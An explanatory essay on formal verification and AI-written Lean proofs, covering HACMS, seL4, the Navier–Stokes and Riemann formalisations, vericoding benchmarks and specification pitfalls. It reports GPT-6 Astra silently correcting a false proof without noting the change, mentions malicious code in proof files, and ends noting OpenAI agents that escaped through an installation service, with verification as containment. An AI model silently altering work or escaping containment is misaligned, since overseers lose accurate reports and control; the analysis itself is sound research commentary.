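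The American defence research agency DARPA then tried to protect whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran for about four and a half years from 2012. Teams from several companies and universities rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. At the start, professional hackers could easily take over the vehicles. In a later test, DARPA gave them six weeks and control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not reach the flight controls from there. The engineers had not verified all the software, but relied on seL4 to keep the parts separate so that a break-in to one could not spread.

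This is strong evidence that verified software can resist attack, though it comes from only one group of hackers working for a limited time. Few developers followed the example. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, attributes this to the amount of expert labour such projects take.

### Millions of lines in days

Formal mathematics was just as laborious. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports how much work it took to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. The table compares this effort with the work on seL4 and two recent projects.

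| Project | Lines of formal proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | about 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (AI, September 2026) | 13 million | 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis (AI, November 2026) | 17 million | about six weeks, including finding the proof |

At the pace of the Kepler project, 13 million lines would have taken people about 520 years of work. This comparison exaggerates the time saved, because AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. When the company Math Inc. formalised a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, its AI produced about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. The 11-day figure also excludes the cost of the computing. Anthropic's Claude was translating a known human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Hales's team had done for the Kepler conjecture.

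The *de Bruijn factor* is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that a very large factor may explain why so few theorems from that field have been formalised in Lean. A large factor matters less when a machine writes the proof. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom turned about 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebraic geometry into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page.

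*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a flow can break down, and a Lean version of it. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to formalise the result.

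The proof describes a vortex that tightens until its speed becomes infinite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof covers statements C and D of the institute's formulation, which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The proof does not settle whether the speed can become infinite without such a force.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026) found that the paper and the Lean code do not match. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. It is evidently enough for the Lean proof, since the whole proof passes, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim. The paper and the code also differ in the statement and proof of a second estimate, which concerns pressure.

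In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

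The model revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final statement. Lean does not check whether the proof follows the paper's argument. If that argument is wrong, the model has to find another one to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The code is therefore good evidence for the theorem, but human referees still need to check the paper. As of 10 September, the Clay Institute had not accepted the result.

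The researchers also argue that no computer program can translate every text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can depend on arbitrarily hard mathematics. People can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics it builds on.

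A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. They had checked four things:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had examined.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
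- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Kumar had demonstrated this kind of attack in July. The Russian-language article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and also found none.

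IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the announcement came in the week Anthropic floated on the stock market. The company's interest in good publicity matters less than usual because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its conditions include publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

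This confirmation was unusually strong because the hypothesis has a short statement that experts had already checked. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

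Other statements depend on far more definitions. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in mathematics, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The company soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had been formalised.

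### From theorems to software

Yao's thesis tested AI on *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. When *A Benchmark for Vericoding* introduced a large set of such tasks in 2025, existing models solved 27% of those in Lean, 44% in a version of the programming language Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof. Yao tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks, letting it search Mathlib and retry after errors with up to 50 model calls per task, and it solved 95.0% of them.

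The 27% and the 95% come from different selections of tasks, and Yao's model had more chances and more help, so better models do not explain the whole increase. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests based on modern code. In all of these tasks, somebody else had already written the specification.

The start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, are trying to verify software that people use, according to Cade Metz of the New York Times. Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, co-founded &Truth. Experts can take years to verify an application by hand, and these companies hope to do it in hours or days. Microsoft has already used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in its SymCrypt library, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Cryptography is a favourable case, because published standards define what its programs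 should compute.

Most software has no such definition, so somebody must first say what the program should do. Even a specification for sorting a list is easy to get wrong. If it requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input fixes the problem. A web browser or a hospital's booking system would need thousands of such requirements, many of which nobody has written down, and users will do things the designers did not expect.

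Kang and Kim explain that a single working attack proves a program unsafe, but a search that finds no attack does not prove it safe, because a better search might find one. Only a proof that covers every input can rule attacks out. Kang and Kim rely on Alan Turing's theorem that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and show that adding a language model does not remove this limit. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, however, and developers can design a program so that a proof is possible, as the seL4 team did.

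### Trust without readers

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it, teaching it and using it in their own work. They thought proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, and so could never come to be trusted in this way.

The Riemann proof is a strong counterexample. Nobody has read it, yet specialists accepted it within a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports Alpöge's view that the proof would be too long for anyone to check on paper. Referees also spent years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture without being able to certify all of it, which led him to formalise it.

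People were still essential, but they examined the statement and the checkers instead of the proof. The 1979 objection still has some force here, because a proof deserves much less trust when nobody has read the specification it is based on. Many experts had read Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, but few people, if any, have read the definitions behind the classification theorem, and the specification of a company's software may have only a handful of readers.

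Reading a proof also gives mathematicians understanding, which checking it with a kernel does not. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the Riemann result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

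### Programs and physical machines

James Fetzer, a philosopher, raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what follows from the text of a program, but cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do when it runs the program, because that can only be learned by experiment.

For mathematics, the objection has little practical weight. The theorem is not about any machine, so hardware matters only for checking the proof. A faulty chip could make a checker accept a false proof, but dozens of people ran the Riemann code on their own machines and several different checkers agreed, so the same fault would have had to affect all of them.

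Fetzer was right about software. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the machine code, so it no longer assumed a correct compiler, but it still assumed correct hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed a family of attacks, including Spectre, that steal secrets by measuring small differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. The seL4 proofs do not model this timing, so such an attack could succeed even if the proofs are correct.

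Verification is still useful. The proof eliminated whole classes of error in the C code, so engineers could concentrate on testing the assumptions. HACMS combined proofs about the software with attacks by hackers on the real vehicle.

### The program and the model that wrote it

Verifying code written by a model does not verify the model. When GPT-5.4 writes a sorting program with a valid proof, the proof covers only that program, not the next one the model writes, and it gives no information about how the model will behave when nobody asks for a proof. Proving properties of the network itself is a separate task, which researchers have so far managed only for networks far smaller than a language model.

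A developer can still use an untrusted model by running only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specification. This protects against mistakes and deliberate sabotage that would violate the specification. But most of what people ask language models for, such as advice or a summary, has no specification, so this method can't be used for it.

Verified software can also help contain a model. A verified version of the installation service through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July might have kept them in, but it would not have made them less likely to look for another way out.
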